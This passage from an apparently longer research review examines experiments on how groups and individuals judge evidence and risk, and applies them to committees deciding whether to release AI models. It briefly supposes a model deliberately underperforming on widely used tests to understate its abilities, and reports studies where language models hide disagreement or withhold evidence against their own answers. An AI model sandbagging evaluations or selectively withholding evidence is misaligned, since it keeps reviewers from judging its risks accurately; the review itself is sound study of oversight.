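Other experiments have had less encouraging results. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals and groups on 15 kinds of bias. Groups sometimes reduced a bias, sometimes enlarged it and sometimes reproduced it. Enlarging it was the most common result, but the margin was too small to establish a general rule. For each of seven biases, the researchers found only one study.

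Some of the biases studied could easily affect a release decision. One study found that groups gave more weight than individuals to money they had already spent and could not recover. Groups were also generally more confident than individuals, though findings conflicted on whether they were overconfident. The evidence on neglect of base rates, the starting probabilities in Bayes' rule, was mixed. Groups relied more on details of the particular case but did not necessarily pay less attention to the base rate.

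Kerr and colleagues explain the mixed results by asking how a group turns its members' initial views into a decision. If the largest faction wins, a group exaggerates whatever most members already think. If one member with the right answer can persuade everyone, the group does well even when most members start out wrong. The difference is large for groups of five whose members make mistakes independently:

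| Individuals who are wrong | Groups wrong if the majority wins | Groups wrong if one correct member persuades everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 80% | 94% | 33% |

Real groups often fall between the last two columns, even on similar problems. In the Linda experiment without a reward for the right answer, 58 percent of individuals were wrong. Under majority rule, 62 percent of trios would have been wrong, but only 26 percent were. Earlier studies of the conjunction fallacy in Kerr and colleagues' review had results closer to majority rule, with groups making more errors than individuals when individual errors were common and fewer when they were rare.

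The same reasoning applies to information that people ought to ignore. Suppose five reviewers decide by majority, and news that a competitor is about to launch its own model makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to vote for release. The news has no bearing on whether their own model is dangerous. In a close case, where each reviewer's chance of voting for release rises from 50 to 60 percent, the committee's chance of approving it rises from 50 to 68 percent. In an easy case, where each reviewer's chance rises from 85 to 95 percent, the committee's rises only from 97 to almost 100 percent. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) notes a similar implication for trials, that juries should be expected to resist improper information better than individual jurors only in relatively extreme cases. Companies have most reason to consult a committee in close cases, so majority voting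 would increase this kind of bias where it does the most harm.

One member's ability to persuade everyone else can also be dangerous. People recognize an answer as correct by standards they already share, and those standards may be wrong. Kerr and colleagues give the example of Galileo's inquisitors, who thought it plainly correct that everything revolved around the Earth, despite his evidence that Jupiter had moons. Similarly, if reviewers at a company share a mistaken belief, such as that a certain safeguard cannot fail, a wrong argument could seem conclusive to them. If 30 percent of individuals start out wrong and any one of them can persuade the rest of a group, groups of five will be wrong 83 percent of the time.

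### Accuracy, speed and a changing world

The card game and the lotteries gave people all their evidence at once, but a review body often has to decide whether to act now or wait for another test. The economist Alan Blinder faced a similar problem as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and formed the impression that committees were slow to change course. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested this by having groups of five Princeton students play two games both alone and together.

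In the first game, an electronic urn started with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At a random point within the first ten draws, it changed to 70 percent of one color. Players knew that a change was coming but not when or toward which color. They could draw up to 40 balls before guessing the new majority color. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for each draw between the change and the guess.

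Groups guessed correctly 89 percent of the time and individuals 84 percent. Groups waited an average of 6.6 draws after the change and individuals 6.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the groups' advantage in accuracy came from early rounds, when players were still learning. Excluding the first ten rounds under each arrangement reduced that advantage from 5 percentage points to about 3.

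In the second game, players set interest rates in a simulated economy, much as a central bank does, to keep unemployment near 5 percent and inflation near 2 percent. A lasting shock hit the economy at an unknown moment, and players had to distinguish it from random fluctuations. Individuals' first rate change was in the wrong direction 16 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for groups. Groups again reacted about as quickly as individuals.

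"As quickly" here means after seeing the same amount of information, not after the same amount of time. Blinder and Morgan did not time the players, but were sure that groups took longer in the urn game. A review committee might therefore need no more test results than one person would before deciding, though it might well need more time.

It also made little difference whether groups decided by majority or had to be unanimous. Once three or four players agreed, the others almost always agreed immediately. This saved time, but it meant a unanimous decision was not much stronger evidence than a majority one. Blinder and Morgan's follow-up, *Leadership in Groups*, broadly replicated the monetary-policy results. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, and groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one.

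Players in these games knew that a change would happen. In *Decisions from Experience*, Lejarraga, Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2014) studied people who knew only that a change might happen. Twenty individuals and 20 groups of three played six games, each with 100 choices between two "money machines". After every choice they saw what both machines would have paid. One machine's chance of winning stayed the same, while the other's changed partway through, so that the better machine became the worse one. In one game, the changing machine's chance of winning fell gradually from 90 to 50 percent, while the other's stayed at 70.

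Groups chose the better machine 77 percent of the time and individuals 69 percent, until the better machine became the worse one. After that, groups chose the machine that was now better 45 percent of the time and individuals 53 percent. Neither did significantly better over the whole experiment.

One explanation is that groups remember more. Their choices were closer than individuals' to those of a simple model that gives every past result equal weight. Equal weighting works well until the machines change, then works badly because the old results are out of date. But if memory were the whole explanation, groups should have had more trouble with sudden changes than with gradual ones, and they did not.

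The individuals may not have been especially good at noticing the change, either. After it happened, individuals and groups shifted their choices by about the same amount, and individuals still chose the better machine only about half the time. Individuals had switched between machines more often from the start, so they were less committed to the one that became worse. Lejarraga and colleagues also found no such reversal in one of the six games and could not explain why. The study is small, and it is stronger evidence that groups lose their advantage after an unexpected change than that individuals adapt well.

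Such changes are common between reviews of AI models. A developer may train a new version, connect the model to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. Suppose a committee has seen 20 reassuring test results on earlier versions and then sees five alarming ones on the latest. If it gives all 25 results equal weight, only 20 percent of its evidence is alarming, even though every result on the version it has to judge is alarming. Earlier results still matter if the versions are similar, so the committee has to judge how similar they are before counting those results. Members who remember the old results well and have approved several versions together may find this harder than a newcomer would. Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that groups making repeated decisions may benefit from outsiders who do not share their memories, although they did not test this.

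### Students, known odds and the same evidence

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students, most of whom had no specialist knowledge and could lose only a few dollars. Members of a review body know far more about their subject, which may leave fewer mistakes for colleagues to correct. If an expert makes a given error only 5 percent of the time, discussion cannot reduce the rate of that error by more than 5 percentage points. Members also have careers and working relationships to protect, so a junior reviewer may find it harder to correct a senior one than a student would to correct a stranger.

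Most of the experiments also gave participants the probabilities. In the card game, everyone knew how many black cards each side could have, so a player who understood the problem could settle an argument with arithmetic. Reviewers have to estimate the likelihood ratio of each test result themselves, so two of them can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree, for example because only one suspects contamination. The money-machine experiment didn't state the probabilities, but players saw the result of every choice immediately, which a review body rarely does.

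Finally, the members of each group all saw the same cards, balls or payoffs, so talking could help them reason better but could not give them new facts. This may understate how useful a group can be. Suppose five people in the urn game had each watched separate draws from the same urn and then voted. If each was right 84 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would have been right 97 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the groups that discussed a single series of draws. That would have taken five times as many draws, but a review body's members often arrive with different findings anyway. Whether they gain from this depends on whether they share these findings with each other, which group members in these experiments did not need to do.

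## Experiments on pooling evidence that is spread among members

Most research on whether group members share information that only they have goes back to an experiment with students at Miami University in Ohio. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 traits, such as a grade point average or a position on dormitory visiting hours, which other students had rated as positive, negative or neutral. Candidate A had eight positive traits, four negative and four neutral, while B and C each had four positive, four negative and eight neutral.

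In some groups, every member read all 16 facts about each candidate. In the others, each member read only 10, of which eight went to everyone and two went to nobody else. Stasser and Titus distributed the facts so that A would look worse than he was. In one version, everyone learned all of A's faults and all of B's strengths, but each member learned only a few of A's strengths and one of B's faults.

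| Candidate | What the group held in total | What each member saw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 positive, 4 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative |
| B | 4 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 1 negative |
| C | 4 positive, 4 negative | 1 positive, 1 negative |

In another version, B looked best to two members and C looked best to the other two. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to make the groups examine the evidence more thoroughly.

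The students read the descriptions, handed them back and privately recorded which candidate they preferred. They then met to agree on a choice, knowing that the others might have different information. The table shows how often they chose A.

| Information | Individuals before the meeting | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has all the facts | 67% | 83% |
| Facts split, members lean toward B | 25% | 24% |
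| Facts split, members divided between B and C | 21% | 12% |

The groups with split information chose A only 18 percent of the time. This was no better than their average member had done before the meeting, and the extra disagreement did not help. Students who had read everything and talked to nobody chose A 67 percent of the time, although each group of four had the same facts between them. An executive who reads every report may therefore judge better than a committee whose members have each read some of them.

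The candidate with the most support before the discussion usually won. Seven groups with split information did choose A, but all seven included at least two people who already preferred him. Stasser and Titus also asked students before and after the discussion what they remembered. Afterward, students in the groups with split information remembered more of the winner's strengths, most of which they had already read about, but no more of his faults.

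### How large the effect is across studies

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Groups facing hidden profiles spent much more of their discussion on facts every member knew than on facts only some members knew, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. Across all kinds of tasks, groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42.

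That correlation was 0.50 in studies of how much private information members exchanged, and 0.32 in studies of how openly they communicated in general. The second kind of study often relied on members' own ratings, so a committee that describes its meetings as open may still not exchange the facts that matter. The correlation was only 0.21 for objective results such as profits, and it does not prove that sharing causes good decisions, because more capable groups may both share more and decide better.

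Groups shared more information when their members were similar and when more members could have found the right answer alone. The groups that most needed to share information therefore tended to share the least. A review body made up of a cybersecurity expert, a biologist and a lawyer could have this problem, since each knows things the others do not.

According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found that groups discussed substantially more shared than private information. Lu and colleagues estimated that these groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with complete information. They also found that decisions depended more on how many of the private facts came up at all than on what share of the discussion was about them.

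A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. This suggests that a chair does not need to stop members from discussing a well-known benchmark, as long as members also mention every private finding.

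### Too few people to mention it, and nobody to correct it

Shared facts have an advantage even if nobody is biased. A shared fact comes up if any member remembers and mentions it, while a private fact comes up only if the one person who knows it does. Suppose each of four members remembers any given fact with probability 0.33 and mentions everything they remember. The chance that a fact comes up is then

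shared fact: 1 − (1 − 0.33)⁴ = 0.80

private fact: 0.33

The figure of 33 percent comes from *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, in which Lightle, Kagel and Arkes repeated the candidate experiment with money at stake. It is the share of the facts that students remembered. Groups earned $1 for each positive trait of the candidate they chose and lost 50 cents for each negative one. With the facts distributed as in the first table, A was worth $6 and B was worth $2. But a group that remembered a third of what it had read, and shared all of that honestly, would on average have valued A at about $1 and B at about $2.50. The researchers calculated that members needed to remember 58 percent of the facts to have an even chance of finding the best candidate.

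Only 2 of 18 groups chose the best candidate when members had to rely on memory. When members could take their information sheets into the meeting, all 12 groups did. The rounds with sheets always came last, so practice may have helped, but the difference is very large. The obvious remedy is for people to bring their evidence to the meeting in writing. Review bodies generally work from documents, so forgetting should be less of a problem for them than it was for these students.

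In a second experiment, Lightle and colleagues gave students less to remember by reducing the traits to seven per candidate. Students now remembered 85 percent of their facts correctly. If they had shared everything they remembered and made no mistakes, groups should have found the best candidate 78 percent of the time, but they found it 35 percent of the time.

The reason seems to be faulty memory rather than reluctance to speak. Groups had checklists for recording each candidate's traits, and they completed most of them. In 93 percent of cases they chose the candidate who scored highest on their checklist, or tied for highest. But some of the entries were wrong, because students misremembered about 13 percent of what they had read. Groups corrected 88 percent of the mistakes about shared facts, which other members had also read. If someone misremembered a private fact, nobody else had the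 information to correct it. The private facts favored the best candidate, so the uncorrected mistakes mostly hurt him.

Lightle and colleagues estimated that groups would have been right 67 percent of the time if they had corrected mistakes about private facts as often as mistakes about shared ones. This difference would account for almost half of the failures. Members can notice that they disagree only about shared facts, which may also explain why groups spend so much time on them. The researchers conclude that the poor results come more from the structure of hidden profiles than from flaws in how groups discuss information. Whatever the cause, a company's committee would still reach the wrong answer.

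Written notes alone don't solve this problem, because a specialist can misread a test result and then accurately report the misreading from notes. A second person can catch such errors if they know enough about each important private finding to check it, for example by reading the red team's raw logs as well as its summary. Lightle and colleagues recommend some such duplication. Duplication takes reviewers' time, so it makes most sense for findings that could change the decision.

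### When members hear the evidence and discount it

Even a group that shares every fact can fail if its members have already made up their minds. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested this in 2003 with participants working alone. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) describes the experiments. Participants first read part of the evidence and formed a preference. They then read a transcript of an invented discussion that included all the facts but reached no decision. Few participants whose first facts had pointed to a wrong answer found the right one. Participants rated facts that supported their first choice as better evidence than facts that contradicted it, which helped explain why they stuck to it.

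People may do this without meaning to defend their choice. They see no need to check a fact that fits what they believe, but they look for flaws in one that contradicts it. Since most evidence has some weakness, they tend to find one.

Another explanation was possible because people in the invented transcript confirmed every shared fact that someone mentioned, which could have made those facts more convincing. Faulmüller and colleagues therefore gave some participants a first impression that favored one candidate, while the other people in the transcript confirmed facts that favored a different one. They also ran an experiment without any features of a conversation. They concluded that first preferences distort people's judgment even without these influences. By comparing their participants with real groups, they estimated that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile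 even if members exchanged every relevant fact.

This seems to conflict with the 12 groups that all succeeded when they had their information sheets. Only 5 of the 48 preferences their members recorded beforehand were for the best candidate, so nearly everyone had to change their mind. They could probably do so because every trait had a fixed dollar value, which let them add up the values for each candidate once they had shared the facts. Participants in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiments had to decide for themselves how much it mattered that a professor did not allow interruptions during lectures, which left much more room to discount an unwelcome fact.

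Review bodies face both kinds of question, but the weight of a test result is usually open to argument. A reviewer who starts with a 10 percent probability that a model is dangerous and hears three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, should end up at 88 percent. If the reviewer finds a reason to treat each ratio as only 2, the result is 47 percent, even though colleagues have shared everything they know.

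If this explanation is right, reviewers should see all the findings before they settle on a view. A committee that wants independent judgments might ask members for estimates before they hear each other's evidence, but this gives them a position to defend. The committee could reduce this problem by circulating all the findings first and then asking members to make their estimates separately.

### Private signals about a risky investment

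*Risk taking and information aggregation in groups* (Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton, 2015) describes an experiment that came closer to judging probabilities than choosing a job candidate does. The members of a group faced a common investment risk. Participants saw private signals about the investment and also learned of signals that others reported, so the researchers could measure how much weight they gave to their own signals and to other people's.

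Many participants gave less weight to other people's information when it agreed with their own signal, and more weight when it conflicted. This is almost the reverse of what Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found. One possible reason is that people become less attached to a single abstract signal than to a candidate they have read about and chosen. Another is that they see agreement as mere repetition.

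It is right to treat two reviewers' agreement as repetition when they have read the same test result, but wrong when their evidence is independent. A committee that habitually did this would be too slow to become alarmed in cases like that of the four reviewers who each say 10 percent but whose combined evidence supports 75 percent.

### Hidden profiles for language models

Since 2025, researchers have given similar problems to groups of language models. These experiments help distinguish between the explanations because each model's clues can stay in its context throughout the discussion, which makes forgetting unlikely.

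*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles. In one of them, four models must choose where to evacuate people. All four are told that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, and that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. One model is also told that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Each clue seems minor, but together they rule out West City. The other two models are given clues that rule out East Town, so North Hill is the right answer.

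Across 15 models, groups were right 30 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 81 percent for single models given all the facts. Li and colleagues also gave three of the problems to people, who had the same difficulty to a lesser degree. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, but Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, found large gaps in newer models too.

| Who was tested | Group with split facts, after ordinary discussion | Individuals with all the facts |
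|---|---|---|
| People, 3 problems (Li and colleagues) | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, the same 3 problems (Li and colleagues) | 23% | 73% |
| 15 models, HiddenBench (Li and colleagues) | 30% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro, HiddenBench (Babu and colleagues) | 43% | 95% |
| 12 models, travel planning (Babu and colleagues) | 50% | 37% |

The last row is an exception. On a set of travel-planning problems, groups that talked did better than single models that had all the facts. A model, or an executive, can have every fact and still combine them poorly.

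On HiddenBench, the main difficulty was getting the facts into the discussion. When Li and colleagues made each GPT-4.1 model reveal everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on 18 problems rose from 4 percent to 93 percent. Telling the models to share all their information was much less effective, raising accuracy to 47 percent on the three problems in the table. The models often agreed on an answer before any of them asked what the others knew. Larger groups gained less from discussion. The improvement was 35 percentage points for groups of three and less than 1 point for groups of seven, although most group sizes had only a few problems.

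Babu and colleagues kept the facts split among the models but added a controller that chose who spoke next and what to ask for. It could request a new fact, ask a model to explain a disagreement or challenge the leading answer, but it did not answer the problem itself. The best version raised average accuracy on HiddenBench from 26 percent to 83 percent. The controller's most helpful move was to ask for useful facts from the models that had spoken least. The method needs much more computation than ordinary discussion because it tries out several possible next messages before choosing one.

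### Silence and selective evidence

Models can also disagree with a group without telling it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied when discussion can rescue a group whose majority starts out wrong. Their mathematical model uses three quantities:

- c is how often a member who disagrees with the majority hides it.
- a is how often a member who hides disagreement then adopts the majority's answer.
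- γ (gamma) measures how strongly open disagreement moves members toward the right answer, after subtracting moves in the wrong direction.

A small minority with the right answer grows if open disagreement wins over more members than silence loses:

(1 − c) × γ > c × a

This condition is equivalent to c < γ/(γ + a). If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, discussion can correct the group only if members hide their disagreement less than 55 percent of the time. If silent members adopt the majority's answer more readily, so that a is 0.9, the limit falls to 40 percent.

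Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine language models by comparing the answers the models gave the group with those they gave when told nobody would see them. The further a group's silence exceeded the limit, the less the group gained from discussion. This held on the researchers' own hidden-profile problems and on two of three other problem sets, while the third gave no clear result. Models hid their disagreement less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

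Models that reason at length before answering were more willing to disagree openly, but they tended to share evidence that supported their own answer and withhold evidence that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that does not reason at length, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. A committee whose members all argue frankly for their own positions could have the same problem. Asking each member for the best evidence against their own view would address it more directly than asking them to speak up.

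*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* concludes from these experiments that a group cannot necessarily use information just because one member has it. The experiments do not show that people and models fail for the same reasons. The results for models are most directly useful to a company that wants several AI agents to review evidence together. For human committees, they mainly add evidence that forgetting cannot be the whole problem.

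A language model can also help people share what they know. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) had 138 groups of three people choose among candidates for a faculty job in an online chat. Each member knew two facts about the best candidate that the other two did not. Without help, groups mentioned an average of only 1.7 of these six facts, and all three members chose the best candidate in 33 percent of groups. When a language model summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement, the figure was 57 percent.

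More sharing explains only part of that improvement. Groups mentioned 2.3 of the six facts when the model addressed everyone together. When it messaged members privately, they mentioned 1.9, which was not clearly more than groups without help, yet they were right as often as the groups it addressed together. Groups with a facilitator were also more likely to agree unanimously, and Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members chose the best candidate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from groups that already leaned toward the best candidate and now persuaded the last member to agree.

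### Are hidden profiles too artificial to matter?

One objection to this research is that the experimenters choose which facts everyone sees so that those facts will mislead, and few real decisions come with evidence arranged this way. HiddenBench also generated 200 candidate problems and kept 57 that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only some of them. This selection took place before the models had talked to each other, so the problems were not chosen because discussion fails on them. Still, a company cannot use success rates on such problems to estimate how often its own committee will be wrong.

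A simple calculation suggests how often hidden profiles might arise by chance. Suppose four reviewers share five findings and each has one that the others lack. The nine findings are independent and count equally, and each has a 70 percent chance of pointing to the right answer. In about 9 percent of cases, no reviewer has more evidence for the right answer than against it, but the nine findings together favor it. A single reviewer with six findings would be right 84 percent of the time, and a committee that pooled all nine would be right 90 percent of the time. Hidden profiles would be uncommon, but they would include most of the cases in which pooling could change the answer.

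Hidden profiles, in which the evidence all members share points to the wrong answer and the evidence only some members hold points to the right one, could be more common in reviews of AI models because shared findings are often not independent. If a model deliberately underperforms on a widely read set of tests, every result from those tests will understate its abilities. The evidence that the results are wrong may come from one red-teamer's conversation with the model, or from an incident like the one at Hugging Face that the security team hears about first.

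Sharing information also seems to help when there is no hidden profile. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found correlations of 0.36 and 0.37 between information sharing and performance on tasks without one, compared with 0.53 for hidden profiles with a demonstrably right answer. Each of the lower figures comes from only four studies. But private evidence can change how large a risk looks even when everyone agrees on its direction, as in the invented case of the committee that settled on 35 percent when it had evidence for 80 percent.

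Strangers with a few minutes to talk are also unlike an expert committee, whose members can ask for another test, postpone a decision and find out which colleague ran which experiment. But expertise does not remove the bias toward shared information. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose. The physicians were more likely to bring up shared information than private information, and they brought it up earlier. Familiarity among members may help more than expertise. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when the clues were split. The acquainted groups pooled their information, while the strangers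 tended to add up their individual opinions.

Private evidence can also support the choice that members already favor. Stasser and Titus noted that if each member knows a different argument for that choice, sharing the arguments should make the whole group more confident in it.

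## Experiments on risky choice and on polarization

Members who pool private evidence can rightly end up more confident than any of them was before. But groups also become more extreme when nobody has learned anything new, and researchers first noticed this in decisions about risk. In a 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner found that groups accepted more risk than their members had alone. Psychologists called this the "risky shift". It contradicted the common belief at the time that a group would be about as cautious as its average member, or more cautious.

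### From risky shifts to group polarization

The early experiments used imaginary dilemmas. In one, an engineer can keep a secure job or join a new company that will pay much better if it survives. Participants choose the lowest chance of the company surviving, from 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10, at which they would advise the engineer to join. A lower number means accepting more risk. If five people answer 3, 5, 5, 5 and 7, their average is 5. A group that then agrees on 3 has made a risky shift, and one that agrees on 7 has made a cautious shift.

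*Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962) reports a risky shift across 12 such dilemmas. Members still accepted more risk when they answered again in private and two to six weeks later, so they had not just given way to the group. In *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences*, Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1963) found the same shift when participants risked physical pain and losing money.

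However, Belovicz and Finch (1971) pointed out in *A Critical Analysis of the "Risky Shift" Phenomenon* that almost all the evidence came from a single questionnaire. Groups shifted toward caution on other tasks, and even on some of the questionnaire's own dilemmas. In *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues had people bet on one of two events and kept the expected winnings constant. Groups became more cautious than individuals when the events had probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, but tended toward risk at 80 and 20 percent.

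In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni proposed that shifts in both directions were part of a more general pattern they called group polarization, in which discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. In their experiment, which did not involve risk, French students who mildly approved of President de Gaulle approved of him more after discussing him, and students who were mildly critical of Americans became more critical. According to an overview by the research database EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni found the effect likely on subjects that people feel personally involved in. Most members of a review body probably feel personally involved in whether to release a model their company has built.

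### Arguments and comparison

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations. According to persuasive-arguments theory, the members of a group that leans toward release probably know more reasons for releasing the model than for holding it back. Each member knows only some of these reasons, so during the discussion everyone hears more new arguments for release than against it. According to social comparison theory, people want to seem at least as committed as their colleagues to what the group values. Reviewers who thought they were unusually supportive of release may become more so to stand out when they find that everyone else is equally supportive.

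The theories make different predictions about a group that starts out evenly divided. The two sides should move further apart if people mainly compare themselves with those on their own side, but closer together if people respond to arguments, because each side hears reasons it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 students in which the sides moved much closer together. The groups also showed the usual polarization, but it was small by comparison. The sides converged most on less popular topics, where people had presumably heard fewer of the arguments before.

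*Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone can adequately explain polarization. It replies to Sanders and Baron, who argued in 1977 that social comparison motivates people to shift their positions and that arguments make the shift easier. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 literature review concluded that both processes contribute and that arguments usually have the larger effect.

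People can also become more extreme by repeating themselves. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who stated their views more often became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. A review committee that discusses the same reassuring benchmark result at four meetings could therefore become more confident each time without seeing any new evidence.

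### Lotteries with real money

Economists have compared groups and individuals using lotteries that pay real money. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between a safer lottery and a riskier one, while the chance of winning the higher prize gradually rises. More cautious people wait longer before switching to the riskier lottery. The experimenters state the probabilities, so these studies measure how much risk people accept, not how well they estimate it.

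Some studies found that groups were more cautious than individuals. For *Group and individual risk preferences* (2009), Masclet, Colombier and colleagues recruited salaried and self-employed workers and had groups choose by voting. Groups were more likely than individuals to choose the safe lotteries. A 2006 working paper by Masclet and colleagues reports that cautious members were less likely to change their preferences, and that people who liked risk were more willing to decide alone. If the same is true at a company, its committees may be more cautious than its lone decision-makers partly because more cautious people choose to join them.

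In other studies, whether groups and individuals chose differently depended on how they were compared or on the lottery. Baker, Laury and Williams (2008), in *Comparing Small‐Group and Individual Behavior in Lottery‐Choice Experiments*, found no significant difference, on average, between the choices of groups of three and those of separate individuals. But when the same people chose alone and then together, the groups chose the safer lottery more often than their members had, on average, when alone.

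Shupp and Williams (2008), in *Risk preference differentials of small groups and individuals*, asked people the most they would pay to enter a lottery. According to an earlier working paper with the same title, 52 individuals and 16 groups of three valued lotteries that offered a 10 to 90 percent chance of winning $20 per player. Groups were more cautious than individuals about the riskiest lotteries but tended to be less cautious about the safest ones. Releasing a model that is probably harmless is more like entering one of the safest lotteries. However, a player who loses a lottery loses only the price of a ticket, so the result is weak evidence of how a group would treat a small chance of catastrophe.

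Zhang and Casari (2009), in *How groups reach agreement in risky choices*, found that groups took slightly more risk than individuals. Groups of three chose between a sure 50 tokens and a chance of winning 150. When the gamble was worth more on average than the sure payment, individuals took it 57 percent of the time and groups 62 percent. The majority's choice prevailed in 81 percent of disagreements. Minorities prevailed more often when they favored the choice that a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, would make.

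Morone and Temerario (2015), in *Eliciting Preferences Over Risk*, gave Zhang and Casari's lotteries and another set to 300 students, who chose alone and then in 100 groups. They found no significant difference between individuals and groups with either set, whether a group's choice was the majority of its members' individual choices or one they agreed on after talking. They suspect that Zhang and Casari's groups took more risk because a group that failed to agree earned nothing, which pressured cautious members to give in. But they did not test that rule, and the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether groups talked online or in person.

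These studies provide no general reason to expect a committee to be more or less cautious than an executive. An older experiment suggests that a committee's authority could affect how much risk it accepts. In *The Group Risky Shift Effect*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, 48 groups chose gambles that involved another person. Groups that only gave advice chose riskier gambles than groups whose decisions were binding, and groups of friends chose riskier gambles than groups of strangers. One thesis is weak evidence, but most review bodies at AI companies are more like its advisory groups than like groups that decide for themselves.

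### Does anyone change their mind?

Majority voting exaggerates whatever most members already prefer, so a group can seem bolder or more cautious than its members even when nobody changes their mind. A researcher comparing groups with individuals could mistake this effect for a risky or cautious shift.

Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009), in *Group versus individual decision-making*, tested this explanation with groups of five. For each choice, they ranked a group's members from most to least cautious and identified the one in the middle. The group made the same choice as this median member about 96 percent of the time, with or without discussion. Whenever at least 60 percent of individuals preferred one lottery, an even larger share of groups chose it.

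The averages below come from *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, a later version with more groups. Everyone made ten choices between a safer lottery that paid $6.00 or $4.80 and a riskier one that paid $11.50 or $0.30. A risk-neutral person would choose the safer lottery five times.

| Who chose | Average number of safe choices out of ten |
|---|---|
| All members, each alone | 6.31 |
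| Median member of each group | 6.44 |
| Groups after discussion | 6.41 |

Groups were significantly more cautious than their average member, but not than their median member. So at least part of an apparent shift toward caution can come from how groups combine opinions. The same may be true of Baker and colleagues' finding that groups were more cautious than their average member. The difference was also tiny, at 0.1 choices out of ten.

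The later version also weakened one piece of evidence for persuasive-arguments theory. In another game, groups decided how many tokens to return to someone who had sent them a gift. In the 2009 draft, the member one place more selfish than the median gained influence when groups could talk, which suggested that selfish arguments were especially persuasive. In the later version, which had more data, the members on either side of the median had similar influence, so their effects roughly canceled out.

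However, the median does not fully explain group decisions. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, found that mock juries tended to award higher damages than their median member had favored beforehand. When people in the lottery experiments later chose alone, they moved toward their previous group's decision. Members with extreme preferences moved most, so discussion brought opinions closer together.

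Groups' choices in the lottery task varied less than individuals' did, with a standard deviation of 0.86 safe choices compared with 1.30. This suggests a more modest advantage for committees, which is that they can protect a company from an unusually reckless or timid executive even if they are no better at judging risk on average. But a committee cannot correct a tendency toward risk or caution that most of its members share.

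### When two camps see the same evidence

Belief polarization, which is different from group polarization, happens when two opposing camps see the same evidence and move further apart. It can occur without any discussion.

In the best-known experiment on belief polarization, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. All of them read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. At the end, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed.

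Lord and colleagues had asked people how much their views had changed, instead of measuring their views before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, again found that some people said they had become more extreme. But when they compared people's attitudes before and after reading the evidence, the two sides had not moved apart. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. On average, people on both sides moved in the direction of the evidence if they moved at all.

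The finding that people look for faults in studies they disagree with has held up better than the claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart. A divided review committee therefore has more reason to worry that its members will keep their existing views, as people who disagree about AI risk often do, than that every new test result will deepen their disagreement.

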